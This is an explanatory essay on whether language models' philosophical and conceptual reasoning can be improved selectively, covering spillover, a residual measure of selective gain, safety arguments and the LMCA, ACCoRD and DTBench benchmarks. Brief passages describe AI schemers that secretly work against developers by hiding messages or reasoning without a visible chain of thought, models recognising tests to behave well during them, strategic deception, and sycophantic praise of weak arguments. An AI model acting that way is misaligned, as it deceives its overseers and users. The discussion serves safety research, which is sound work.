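# Can philosophical reasoning in language models be improved without improving conceptual reasoning in general?

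## What a selective gain in philosophical reasoning would be

The same large language model can write software, summarise a contract and argue about free will, and its abilities in these fields have tended to improve together. Some researchers want models to become good at philosophy, decision theory and similar subjects ahead of everything else, partly so that models can help people deal with the risks of AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility of "selectively" improving the skills that such work needs. Whether prompting or training can do this is an open question. A method that makes a model better at philosophy may also make it better at every question that people settle by argument, or at all tasks.

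A team might want a model to judge arguments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. One standard case is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds a thousand dollars, and a closed box holds either a million dollars or nothing. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. One argument holds that you should take both boxes because your choice cannot change their contents. A critic might object that people who reason this way nearly always go home with only a thousand dollars. Another might object that no such predictor could exist, which is a poor objection because the case stipulates the predictor. Suppose the model at first gives both objections high marks, but after some tuning it marks the poor one down, as an expert would.

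A model that improves on Newcomb's problem may have learned only about that problem. It may have learned to notice when an objection denies a stipulation, which would also help with thought experiments in ethics and hypotheticals in law. Or it may just be reading more carefully, in which case it might also find more bugs in programs.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a real experiment of this kind. The researchers tuned Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B model on expert ratings of objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. They then tested it on objections it had not seen, rewrites of objections and Mandarin translations. All of these came from one dataset, so they cannot show whether the model also got better or worse at mathematics, programming or other kinds of argument.

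### How developers train and prompt a model

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into a prediction. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast collection of text and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau gives Mounk a simple description of training, in which developers strengthen the model's connections when it gets an answer right, weaken them when it gets one wrong, and repeat this billions of times.

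Pretraining text contains both good and bad arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that a more powerful pretrained model should have more philosophical ability, but that it might take some effort to bring that ability out. This effort, called elicitation, uses prompts, examples or light fine-tuning to get a model to show ability it already has, rather than teaching it something new. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith similarly distinguishes a model's capability to do philosophy of the kind humans would endorse from its disposition to actually do it. He expects sufficiently advanced models to acquire the capability by default, and he treats the disposition as an elicitation problem.

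Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, whereas a prompt changes only its input text. Developers often save effort by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, as the researchers did with Qwen. Although an adapter is small, while attached it alters the model's calculations on every input, including inputs that have nothing to do with philosophy.

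Fine-tuning can elicit an ability a model already has or teach it a new one, and it is often hard to tell which has happened. The Qwen researchers trained on a few hundred rated objections and concluded that models are "pretty under-elicited" on conceptual reasoning. The small amount of data supports them, since a few hundred ratings are hardly enough to teach a model philosophy, but they might be enough to teach it the rater's habits.

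A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so it can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. A model can also answer without writing any reasoning. In the Qwen experiment, the model read an objection, and the researchers calculated the model's rating directly from the probabilities it gave to the digits 0 to 9.

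Developers have improved chains of thought largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This requires tasks whose answers can be checked easily and automatically, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a coding problem with tests. Whether to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is not such a task, because there is no established answer to check against.

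### Conceptual questions, and philosophy among them

Cooper and colleagues define a conceptual question, roughly, as one that has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but that people can make progress on by considering and debating arguments.

This definition does not depend on how difficult a question is. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or whether a fast algorithm for factoring large numbers exists, but both questions are non-conceptual because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. Whether a chemical causes cancer is also typically a non-conceptual question, since there are accepted ways of finding out. Questions about ethics, free will and consciousness are conceptual. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual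 question, while whether a given set of axioms is inconsistent is a mathematical one.

Few of the large philosophical debates have ever ended, so the claim that argument brings progress needs some defence. Cooper and colleagues answer that people can often evaluate an argument when they cannot evaluate its conclusion, especially if they know what has already been said. Their example is an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. The objection is that utilitarianism gives strange results when the amounts of good are infinite. This is a sensible point to raise with someone who has not considered infinite cases, but it is nearly irrelevant to someone who has explicitly restricted the theory to finite ones. A reader can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes comparisons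 of models, gives the same rationale for LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset of expert-rated objections that grew out of this work.

Other descriptions differ slightly. The 2026 text by Cooper and colleagues describes questions where empirical evidence is "limited" and one has to rely heavily on argument, which makes being conceptual a matter of degree. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, applies the word to tasks that are hard to verify but where argument can still make progress. It contrasts the abilities its mentor wants to improve with those it says AI companies already work on, including coding and some kinds of forecasting. In what follows, conceptual reasoning means reasoning about questions that have no accessible ground truth or agreed method, where progress comes through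 argument.

Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for any research that people cannot easily evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and he says that philosophy in his sense is "a narrower domain". Deciding which approach to AI safety deserves more money is conceptual work by his definition, but few people would call it philosophy. On his account, much of what philosophers do is extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, a philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, then tests the proposal on a person whose justified belief is true only by luck. If the proposal conflicts with the philosopher's intuition about the case, the philosopher revises one or the other until they fit together as well as possible.

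Carlsmith adds that some of the standards for doing this well may be specific to humans, or even to particular humans. So a higher score on expert-rated arguments means closer agreement with the experts who rated them, and it is evidence of better philosophy only to the extent that those experts judge well.

### From one subject to general capability

Improvements can therefore vary in scope. The narrowest are in narrow philosophical reasoning, which is skill at one philosophical subject or task, such as decision theory or judging objections to a philosophical argument. An improvement may also extend to philosophy as a whole, so that a model tuned on Newcomb's problem also gets better at judging arguments about personal identity. A broader improvement may cover conceptual reasoning in general, including arguments about policy, strategy and the future of AI. The broadest is in general capability,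 meaning what a model's scores on many unrelated benchmarks, or standard tests, have in common.

General capability is a statistical quantity that researchers have to estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one approach, borrowed from educational testing, where statisticians needed to compare students who had sat different exams. The approach uses many results to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that two models' scores can be compared even if they were not tested on all the same benchmarks.

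These levels are not perfectly nested. Decision theory contains both conceptual questions, such as which theory of rational choice is correct, and exercises with right answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. A model might improve at the exercises because it has become better at calculating, which would raise its decision theory score even if its conceptual reasoning had not changed.

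Most experiments test only whether conceptual reasoning is separate from skill at verifiable tasks. If a model improves at philosophy but not at mathematics, that is evidence that the two are separate, but the gain may still extend to the rest of conceptual reasoning. Finding out whether it does requires testing the model on arguments that are neither philosophical nor checkable, and such tests are harder to build.

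### Two kinds of spillover

Transfer is a change in a model's performance on tasks outside the training set, caused by training on other tasks. Skill spillover is a broader improvement in the same model that was trained or prompted, as when tuning a model on decision theory also makes it better at arguing about policy or writing programs. A researcher can look for spillover directly by giving the model a wide range of tests before and after training. The procedure for a prompt is similar, except that the researcher must also add the same prompt to the unrelated tasks.

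Method spillover is a broader improvement in other models that happens when people reuse a technique, dataset or judge for other skills. The judge in the opening example could cause it. The Qwen researchers say a natural next step is to train other models using such judges' ratings as rewards. A developer who learned to build a good judge of philosophical objections might then use the same method to build one for research proposals or business plans, with ratings from different experts.

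A prompt can have this effect even though it does not change any weights. Suppose an instruction makes a model much better at philosophy by having it state the strongest reply to each objection before rating the objection. Anyone can copy that instruction, and a company can quickly replace "philosophical objection" with "engineering proposal". A developer can also collect the answers that a model gives under the instruction and fine-tune a new model on the best ones, so that it answers the same way without the instruction. The prompt has then influenced the weights of the new model, which the prompt's inventor may never have used.

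### Measuring a selective gain

A higher score in philosophy does not by itself show that a gain is selective, because models that improve in general usually improve at philosophy too. What matters is how much of the rise remains after subtracting the part that broader improvement would lead one to expect. Statisticians call such a remainder a residual:

**selective gain = observed change in the target score − change predicted from the change in broader ability**

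To predict the change in the target score, a researcher first collects the scores of many existing models on both the target test and a measure of broader ability. The researcher then estimates how many points the target score usually rises for each point of broader ability, and multiplies this figure by the change in broader ability that the training or prompting produced.

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tunes a model on arguments in decision theory, and its score on a decision theory test rises 19 points, from 48 to 67 out of 100. Its general capability score also rises, from 50 to 62. Among existing models, each point of general capability usually goes with 1.5 points in decision theory, so the 12-point rise would usually come with an 18-point gain in decision theory. The selective gain is the remaining 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero if noise in the scores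 could move the result by 3 points in either direction. The model got better at decision theory because it got better in general.

A second team, equally invented, gains only 9 points in decision theory, with a rise of 1 point in general capability.

| Invented case | Change in decision theory | Change in broader ability | Usual change in decision theory per point | Predicted change | Selective gain |
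|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team, against general capability | +19 | +12 | 1.5 | +18 | +1 |
| Second team, against general capability | +9 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +7.5 |
| Second team, against conceptual reasoning outside philosophy | +9 | +8 | 0.9 | +7.2 | +1.8 |

The second team's smaller gain is clearly selective when compared with general capability, but not when compared with arguments about policy and strategy, where the model improved almost as much as the usual relation between the two scores would predict. The team has found a way to improve conceptual reasoning without improving everything, but not a way to improve philosophy alone. Whether a gain is selective depends on the broader ability it is compared with, so a claim of selective gain means little if that ability isn't specified.

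A large residual can hide a substantial gain in general capability. If general capability rises by 5 points and decision theory by 20, the residual is large, but so is the side effect that a cautious researcher would want to avoid. Damage to other abilities can also inflate the residual. If tuning makes a model worse at programming and its general score falls, the predicted change becomes negative, and the residual is larger than the actual gain. Any report of results should therefore include the change in broader ability alongside the residual.

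A model could also improve on the target test without getting better at philosophical reasoning. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their 2025 dataset, the objections written by models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote were almost always strong. A model that had merely learned to prefer the researchers' style would score better on this dataset and nowhere else, and the formula would show a selective gain in philosophy.

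The residual also cannot detect method spillover, because it compares one model before and after the change, while method spillover happens in other models, perhaps years later. Finding it requires applying the same technique to a different skill to see whether it works, or looking at what developers did with earlier techniques once they were public.

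## Arguments for and against expecting a selective gain

Supporters and critics of selective improvement have argued mostly from general considerations, such as how models learn and what AI research requires, rather than from tests of a model before and after training.

The case in favour starts from the work that its supporters want models to do. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models match human experts at reducing the risks of AI, the work people do with AI might dwarf the work they do without it. Whether people deal with the risks in time would then depend largely on how early models can help, relative to when they acquire dangerous abilities. From there, the argument for concentrating on conceptual reasoning runs roughly as follows:

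1. Much of the work of reducing AI risk consists of conceptual questions.
2. Developers train models mainly where data are plentiful and feedback is reliable, so ordinary training improves conceptual reasoning less than it improves performance on verifiable tasks.
3. Deliberate effort can improve conceptual reasoning.
4. Such effort brings the useful work forward by more than it brings dangerous abilities forward.

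The conclusion is that people who want to reduce risk should work on conceptual reasoning, because ordinary training improves it least and their effort therefore adds the most there.

Cooper and colleagues give reasons for the premises about safety work and about training, but they say little to defend the fourth premise, which the conclusion depends on most. In the LessWrong version of the announcement, Cooper writes that the team plans further posts "properly arguing the case". Chi Nguyen, another team member, comes close to stating the premise in an update on the fundraising website Manifund. She writes that the team believes conceptual research is "differentially useful" for many safety applications compared with capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful.

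### Safety work and ordinary training

There are good reasons to think much safety work is conceptual. Cooper points out that it involves reasoning about systems more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious comparison, and that people might have to get some decisions right the first time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives the example of an AI system that lobbies a government. The system would have to decide how much persuasion is acceptable and whether the answer changes if a rival system it believes to be dangerous is using far more, which are questions no experiment would settle.

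Carlsmith suggests starting with empirical safety research. He expects that automating it would help people learn how to evaluate conceptual research. If so, improving conceptual reasoning directly is less urgent, although someone would still have to decide which experiments matter.

The claim about training has some support too. Cooper and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts. METR also noted reports that agents were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify. Commercial incentives also support the claim, since customers can't easily compare two models on questions that take decades to resolve, if they are ever resolved. MATS even raises the possibility that ordinary training makes models worse at some of these tasks by making them sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what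 they want to hear. A philosopher may never discover that a model has praised a bad argument, because the argument won't visibly fail the way broken code does when a programmer runs it.

However, conceptual reasoning has been improving under ordinary training. The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of three benchmarks that Cooper and colleagues built, and leading models' scores on it have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. In August 2026 the team loosely estimated that models would begin to saturate LMCA, the largest part of the index, about a year later. For the premise to hold, conceptual reasoning must be improving more slowly than skill at verifiable tasks. The index can't show whether it is, because a point on it has no obvious equivalent in programming or mathematics.

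Even if conceptual reasoning does lag, it may not be easy to improve. Companies may have overlooked it, in which case a small team could make quick gains. Or they may have neglected it because nobody has a good way to tell better answers from worse ones, and outside researchers would then face the same obstacle. The Qwen researchers' conclusion that models are under-elicited fits the first explanation.

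Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the gains to stay within conceptual reasoning. Improving a neglected skill could help companies most if the lack of that skill is limiting much of their other work.

### Weaknesses that safety work shares with AI research

Critics of selective improvement think that AI research and development (AI R&D) and safety research both depend on conceptual reasoning. Current models make poor AI researchers partly because they weigh evidence poorly, mishandle messy conceptual questions, and are unreliable where there is no ground truth. These are also their main faults as safety researchers. If a lack of the same skills is holding back both fields, anyone who improves those skills for safety also hastens the arrival of more dangerous models.

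Conceptual reasoning could matter in R&D. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of a change to a model in two ways and gets conflicting results because one measurement relies on a false assumption that nobody wrote down. She might conclude instead that the effect depends on context, as effects often do, and move on. Finding the assumption is conceptual work, and any AI company would want a model that could do it reliably.

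But AI R&D can use experiments to get around this weakness, which safety work often can't do. Someone with an idea for a new model architecture can train a small version and see whether it learns more efficiently. A company with enough computing power can therefore test a hundred mediocre ideas instead of reasoning its way to a good one, but nobody can run such tests on plans for governing systems more capable than people. So the more that experiments can replace judgement in R&D, the weaker the objection is.

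Recent evidence suggests that weak conceptual reasoning has not stopped models from speeding up R&D. METR studied how much Anthropic's models accelerate the company's own research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes the study as finding that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems). According to Zvi, METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing R&D, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent more.

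There are reasons for caution about this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, so outsiders can't see how much research judgement matters. Hyperdimensional also mentions sceptics who point out that the company's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If the finding is right, though, R&D can accelerate a good deal without expert-level conceptual reasoning, which counts against the claim that R&D must wait for it. The finding leaves open a more modest version of the objection, that R&D would go faster still if models also chose their experiments well. Assessing this version requires knowing how much R&D speeds up when conceptual reasoning alone improves, which METR's figure doesn't measure.

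Supporters sometimes reply that a small team is unlikely to help companies that already spend billions on making their models more capable. This conflicts with their own claim that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve. They cannot consistently hold that a small team can easily improve conceptual reasoning, that better conceptual reasoning makes models better at R&D, and that companies have already found all the easy ways to make models better at R&D. The third claim is the most natural one to give up, because companies may well have overlooked conceptual reasoning. But then companies would learn from a successful project what they had missed.

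*Can AI do philosophy?*, in Bentham's Bulldog, proposes that human philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions the models reach. The resulting models would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and the plan relies on this. A company could run the same process with machine learning researchers as the graders. This would be method spillover, and it could happen even if the original gain were perfectly selective.

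Critics could change their minds if someone improved a narrow ability in a language model by a method that had no use for other abilities. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because a method can look narrow for years before somebody finds a wider use for it. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, looked like a minor prompting trick but later led to new ways of training models.

### Selective gains and differential benefits

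Part of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that training can improve conceptual reasoning alone, which would be a selective gain. The second is that improving conceptual reasoning helps safety more than capabilities, which would be a differential benefit. This second claim is about what people would do with the improvement, so there can be a differential benefit without a selective gain.

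Suppose, with invented numbers, that models will be able to do most safety work in 36 months but will reach some dangerous level of ability in 30 months. A team then publishes a dataset of philosophical arguments, and training on it turns out to improve reasoning of every kind. The dataset brings safety work forward by 10 months, because better reasoning was the main thing that models needed for it, and brings the dangerous level forward by only 4 months. What matters for the differential benefit is the difference:

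**change in safety's lead = months by which safety work comes forward − months by which the dangerous level comes forward**

Here the gain spread well beyond philosophy, yet safety work now arrives in month 26, at the same time as the danger, instead of six months after it. Conversely, a model that improved only at arguments about personal identity would show a selective gain but would probably leave both dates unchanged.

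In the example, people also have 26 months instead of 30 before the dangerous level arrives, which is what critics fear. People campaigning for a pause in AI development, or building technology to verify how much computing power a country uses, lose four months. Better models may not make up for this, because the AI companies would have the best ones and could use them to argue against a pause. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much one expects from safety work that models do, and how much from projects that mainly need time.

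In a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss deferring to AI systems, which means letting them do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors and making strategic decisions. They explicitly want improvements relative to general capability, though they accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. The systems they describe need general capability and the ability to automate AI R&D as well as good judgement on conceptual questions, so a model that excelled only at philosophy would be of no use for this purpose.

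They also want people to defer to models that are only slightly more capable than necessary. More capable models are harder to control and more likely to be schemers, which secretly work against their developers. Better conceptual reasoning might let a company stop training at a weaker model that was still good enough for the work. Some of the improvement would probably carry over to scheming, since a model that plans well can also plan a deception. But scheming also requires skills such as reasoning without a visible chain of thought and hiding messages in ordinary text, which training on philosophical arguments seems less likely to improve. The company could still end up with a less dangerous model at a given level of conceptual reasoning.

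This benefit depends on how the company behaves. If it stops training once its models reason well enough, better conceptual reasoning lets it stop earlier. If it trains until a fixed date, it ends up with a model that is just as large as before and better at strategy. If it never defers to its models, the time people need to check the models' work will limit how much gets done, so better conceptual reasoning may add little to safety while still making the models more dangerous.

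The same reasoning applies to government policy. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that an international AI project speed up helpful capabilities. This works even if dangerous capabilities also advance, as long as the helpful ones get ahead of them.

Critics also doubt the benefit because people can hand research over to models only if the models are good at research and can be trusted. Developers still have trouble preventing sycophancy and dishonesty, and critics expect these problems to delay safety work for longer than any lack of skill, which may disappear as models become more capable. If so, safety researchers would do better to work on trustworthiness. This objection is about priorities, so it could be right even if selective gains were easy to produce. However, it treats skill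 and trustworthiness as more separate than they are, since a model that praises a weak argument to please its user is being untrustworthy and also doing bad philosophy.

### Whether philosophical ability is general ability

Some people doubt that philosophical ability is distinct enough from general ability to be improved separately. Philosophy requires supposing that an imaginary case is real, applying familiar concepts to it, and proposing definitions worth testing. On this view, a model can hardly do philosophy without these general abilities, and once it has them it needs no special training. Carlsmith gives a longer list of abilities that philosophy draws on, including logic, the analytic reasoning used in law, and the calibration and humility of good forecasters. He thinks it plausible that much of philosophy is an extension of clear conceptual reasoning.

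If philosophy uses some of the same skills as other subjects, training that improves those skills should improve reasoning in those subjects too. But philosophy also requires knowledge that is less useful elsewhere, such as the standard replies to a well-known objection. A gain in this kind of knowledge could well be selective. It would be a gain in narrow philosophical reasoning, though, and would do little to help models with the new questions about AI that supporters want them to work on.

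A selective gain may be more likely in some parts of philosophy than in others. Carlsmith suggests that teaching AI systems philosophy, especially ethics, may be less like teaching them mathematics and more like acculturating them into human-specific patterns of reasoning. He contrasts this with safety cases, arguments that a system is safe to use. Different alien species might converge on similar ways of making safety cases, because a prediction about whether a machine will cause harm turns out to be right or wrong. If he is right, training on ethics should improve general conceptual reasoning less than training on safety cases.

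Ethics would still matter for safety. One of Carlsmith's main examples is manipulation. Highly capable systems will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing people are manipulative, sometimes in situations too complicated to explain to the people involved. A model that applies the human concept of manipulation well to new cases might be much safer without being noticeably better at R&D.

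The view that philosophical ability is general ability also suggests that companies will produce good AI philosophers without trying to. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* as a visiting scholar at Forethought, supports this possibility with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured a broad capacity for reasoning, which people later used to do philosophy, even though answering Newcomb's problem correctly gave their ancestors no reproductive advantage. Training models to reason well about verifiable tasks might likewise make them good at philosophy.

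Bentham's Bulldog does not find this conclusive and "could see things going either way". Careful reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more consistent, so a model with mistaken starting points might remain mistaken however well it reasoned. A possible example is causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes and recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Nguyen's team argues on Manifund that an agent with this theory would want its future decisions, and those of its successors, to follow a similar theory, so greater intelligence would not necessarily lead it to a better one. Agents with other decision theories would also tend to preserve their own. The example shows how a model could become a much better reasoner without revising its initial philosophical views, though the views in this case may not be mistaken, since many philosophers think causal decision theory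 is correct.

Training aimed at philosophy might produce mostly selective gains even if models that improve in general also get better at philosophy. Similarly, a physically fit person usually quickly learns to row, but learning to row won't make anyone much better at tennis. A critic who expects philosophical training to improve other abilities needs evidence from models trained on philosophy and then tested on other things.

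A plan by Carl Shulman, which Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising, depends on ways of reasoning that succeed on verifiable tasks also succeeding in philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason differently, so that one might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to simple theories. They would find out which approach worked best in areas where they could check the answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask that system philosophical questions. The plan could fail if different habits of thought work better in philosophy. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics, for example, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. If the plan did work, there would be less reason to look for selective gains, because developers could get a good AI philosopher by building the best general reasoner.

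Carlsmith also expects the capability to arrive by default, but he adds that timing might matter because people want help from systems that exist before superintelligence. He thinks investing in philosophical ability could make more difference if skills generalise poorly and developers need specialised data for each skill.

How well skills generalise therefore affects both the value and the risk of working on philosophy. If they generalise well both to and from philosophy, models will become good at philosophy as they become more capable, outside effort will add little, and whatever it adds will spread to other conceptual reasoning. If they generalise poorly, philosophical ability will lag behind general capability, and targeted work will be more useful and more selective.

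Critics say that models will probably gain conceptual skill by default, but also that working on it would dangerously speed up R&D. These claims are in some tension, though both can be true if the work makes models gain the skill sooner. But supporters of the work can make the same point about timing, since they want models to have the skill early enough to help with safety.

### Comparing gains with harmful skills

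Better reasoning could help a misaligned AI system (one whose aims conflict with its developers') take control, but it could also help researchers prevent this. In *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, WX wants models to reason better and suspects that some way of achieving this would be very good for humanity. But WX finds no explanation of why the improvements that Oesterheld's team and others are seeking would help safety more than they add to the risk. WX proposes that researchers define the qualities of reasoning they value, then measure how improving them affects harmful skills such as strategic deception.

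WX's example is probabilistic consistency. A model is inconsistent if it rates a theory as more likely to be both true and widely accepted than to be true. ACCoRD, one of the three benchmarks in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, tests for this kind of mistake. Researchers could train a model to be more consistent and test it for deception before and after the training. They could then calculate a selective gain, using deception in place of broader ability.

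Such a test could show that a model has become much better at deception even if its general capability score has barely changed. WX asks about both the propensity to deceive and the capability, and these need separate tests. Training might make a model better at deceiving people without making it more inclined to do so, which would matter if later training or a malicious user changed its inclinations. Better reasoning could also help a model recognise a test and behave well during it, in which case a low rate of deception would be weaker evidence after training than before.

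WX also expresses hope for a benchmark of reasoning qualities that developers could safely try to score well on. This would be harder to achieve, because even if one skill improves without the other in a few experiments, training hard for a higher score might raise it in a way that improves both. Some of the skills that safety work requires may not be separable from harmful ones at all. To propose a workable agreement between governments, a model has to anticipate how each will respond, and the model or the people who control it could use the same understanding to manipulate those governments. For skills like these, supporters can't rely on a selective gain and have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harm.

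## Comparisons across existing models

Companies have released hundreds of language models, many of which have been scored on the same tests. If philosophical ability can vary separately from general capability, some models should be much better or worse at philosophy than their other scores suggest. Looking for such models doesn't require training any, but it does require a test of philosophical reasoning. The most developed one is LMCA.

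### How LMCA works

Each item in LMCA pairs a position, usually a short argument, with an objection to it. For the 2025 version, Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. They took others from philosophy coursework and earlier datasets, wrote some themselves, and used models to write most of the text of 68 more. They also generated many objections with models. To find difficult ones, they had their best automated judges rate a large batch and picked from those the judges disagreed on. By August 2026 the dataset contained 560 positions and 1,461 objections.

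Raters give each objection seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the objection refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the objection refutes, so a product of 0.25 means that someone who found the position compelling should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Four more scores cover correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (padding), and whether the objection keeps to a single issue. For the overall score, raters start with the product of centrality and strength and adjust it for insight, errors and padding. An objection gets no credit for an appeal to authority, such as the claim that most philosophers reject the position.

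One position is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection in the dataset is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A person who thinks that nobody is morally obliged to do anything could accept the premise.

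Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the same objection 0.9. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the premise describes a belief but concluded that the premise implicitly makes a moral claim anyway. A better objection in the dataset is that the second premise implies a moral claim, since if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this objection between 0.95 and 1.

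The two objections open with nearly the same words and make the same general accusation, so a model can't tell them apart just by recognising the debate. Cooper and colleagues consider the mistake fairly typical of models, which often reach a wrong verdict without thinking much.

### Scoring a model's ratings

The 2025 paper mainly uses a ranking error, which compares how a model and an expert order objections to the same position. Suppose the expert gives objection *i* a higher overall rating than objection *j*, so that *r*ᵢ > *r*ⱼ. Then:

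**error on the pair = 0 if the model also rates *i* higher; (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/2 if it rates them equally; *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ if it rates *j* higher**

The researchers average this error over the pairs for each position and then over all positions. Suppose an expert rates three objections 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The model misorders only the two weaker objections, which the expert rated 0.3 apart. Its average error over the three pairs is therefore 0.3/3, or 0.1, about what Claude Opus 4 averaged on the real dataset.

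Random ratings produced an error of 0.173. Since a random judge gets about half the comparisons wrong, the expert's ratings of the two objections in a pair must differ by about 0.35 on average. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 ranking, had an error of 0.080, a little under a quarter of that difference.

The ranking error is designed to ignore how high a model's ratings tend to be, because on many other measures a weak model can do well by giving almost everything a middling score. According to Epoch AI, the current leaderboard instead calculates a model's LMCA score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The 2025 results, where lower is better, therefore aren't directly comparable with the 2026 results, where higher is better.

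Even a perfect judge would score below 100, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the objections, and Caspar Oesterheld independently rated 209 of those. On a measure that combines all the scores, his ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

Several people rated the same 52 objections, then resolved most of their large disagreements through discussion. One that remained was over an objection to the claim that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. The objection compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth. Cooper rated it 0.35, while three colleagues rated it between 0.70 and 0.78, because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. The team estimates from the level of agreement among raters that the best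 possible ratings would score about 85.

### The other two benchmarks and the index

ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences on conceptual issues are consistent. Separate copies of the model give probabilities or preference orderings, and a program checks whether these fit together logically. Models generated nearly 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, and Cooper and colleagues use the 567 that they checked themselves. A model can be consistent without reasoning well. For example, a model that gave every statement a probability of 50 per cent would never rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, although it might violate some of the other constraints.

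DTBench tests decision theory with multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice carries information about what similar agents will do. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The attitude questions do not count towards the score, but Epoch's data include how often a model's answers to them match evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for and recommends taking only the closed box.

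The division between capability and attitude questions matters for any claim that a model has become better at philosophy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which studies cooperation between models, gives examples of both from a Newcomb-like question set. One capability question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she faces a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One attitude question is whether two exact copies of an agent should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two models could answer every capability question correctly and still disagree about the copies. Oesterheld and colleagues had already published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions in 2024. Cooper and colleagues group it with datasets about what a theory recommends or which view a model favours, whereas LMCA is about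 how good an argument is.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives LMCA a weight of 60 per cent and the other two benchmarks 20 per cent each. On each, random guessing corresponds to 0. The estimated ceiling follows from the weights:

**0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91**

One fifth of the index therefore comes from questions with determinate answers, which are not conceptual questions by the team's definition. Guessing on DTBench gives 40 per cent correct, so a model with 98 per cent correct scores about 97 after rescaling. A model that went from guessing to 98 per cent correct would gain about 19 points on the index even if its judgement of arguments stayed the same.

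### What the rankings show

As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.1 points either way. Scores had been rising since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off.

The 2025 LMCA ranking broadly follows models' general ability. Within a company, newer models usually beat older ones, and larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same generation. Cooper and colleagues had thought this pattern might not hold, because sycophancy could make a model too lenient on bad arguments and safety training could make it less likely to question widely accepted ideas. Neither effect, if present, was strong enough to change the general order.

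Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash are exceptions. In August 2026, they were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. These may be cases where greater general capability did not bring greater philosophical ability, so the size of their lead on the other benchmarks is worth checking.

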